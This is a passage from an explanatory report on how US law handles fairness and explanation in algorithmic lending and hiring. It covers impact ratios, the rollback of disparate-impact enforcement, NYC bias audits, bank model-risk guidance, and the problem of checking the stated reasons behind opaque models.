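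The ratio ignores sample size. Accepting three of ten women and five of ten men also gives 0.6, but chance could easily produce that difference. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 48% and 50%, the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 samples. The ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, but the lender rejects the first group two and a half times as often.

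An acceptable ratio is also no evidence that individual decisions make sense. A lottery that gives every applicant a 40% chance has an expected ratio of 1, but rejected applicants could learn nothing from it. Predictive multiplicity causes a milder version of this problem, because two models with the same ratio and accuracy can reject different people.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

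According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its offices to close pending complaints based on disparate impact, though workers can still sue on their own.

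The CFPB then changed its position on credit by removing the "effects test" that Regulation B had referred to since 1977. The new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, also states that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. The CFPB adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's view. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. For employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order can't remove it. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact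 claims.

A borrower who is refused a mortgage can therefore still rely on the 2015 decision, but one who is refused a car loan would have to either persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or prove disparate treatment. Disparate treatment is hard to prove if the developer trained the model without using race or sex.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies the impact ratio to automated hiring tools. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under Title VII.

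If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 490 women and 510 men score above the median, a ratio of 0.96. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 25 of them are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios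 above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### How bank supervisors look at models

US bank supervisors are more concerned with how a bank manages its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains guidance that the three federal banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It replaces a 2011 framework, and the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.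 Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

Under the guidance, validators first assess a model's conceptual soundness, including its assumptions, data and design, and then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank continues to monitor the model as customers and markets change. If examining a model's theory is impractical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. A bank could therefore validate an opaque model without interpreting it. But the guidance treats greater complexity as a source of risk, and riskier models call for closer checks, so banks have some incentive to keep their models simple.

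The guidance defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences". An unfair rejection that costs the bank nothing would hardly count as model risk unless it also broke a law. Validators judge performance against the model's objectives, so a model that accurately predicts the wrong target can pass validation, as the hospital's cost model would have.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although banks should still choose suitable controls for them. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

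### No legal test of a true reason

A readable model makes several of these duties easier to meet. A lender with a points card can calculate an applicant's shortfalls by hand, and a supervisor can check them. With an opaque model, the lender needs a separate method to produce the reasons. None of these laws specifies how closely those reasons must match the model's computation or how to measure the match.

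A supervisor can't reliably check the reason stated in a notice by improving the applicant's value for that factor and rerunning the model, because a true reason may not change the decision on its own. In the scorecard example, the debt ratio is a principal reason under either method in the commentary. But raising the applicant's debt points from 10 to 22, the average among those who just passed, brings the total to only 72, below the pass mark of 90.

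For an additive model, the supervisor can check the points instead. If variables act jointly, the principal reasons depend on the chosen baseline, and Regulation B doesn't specify one for such models. No one has yet defined a principal reason for these models in a way that a supervisor can verify and an applicant can use.
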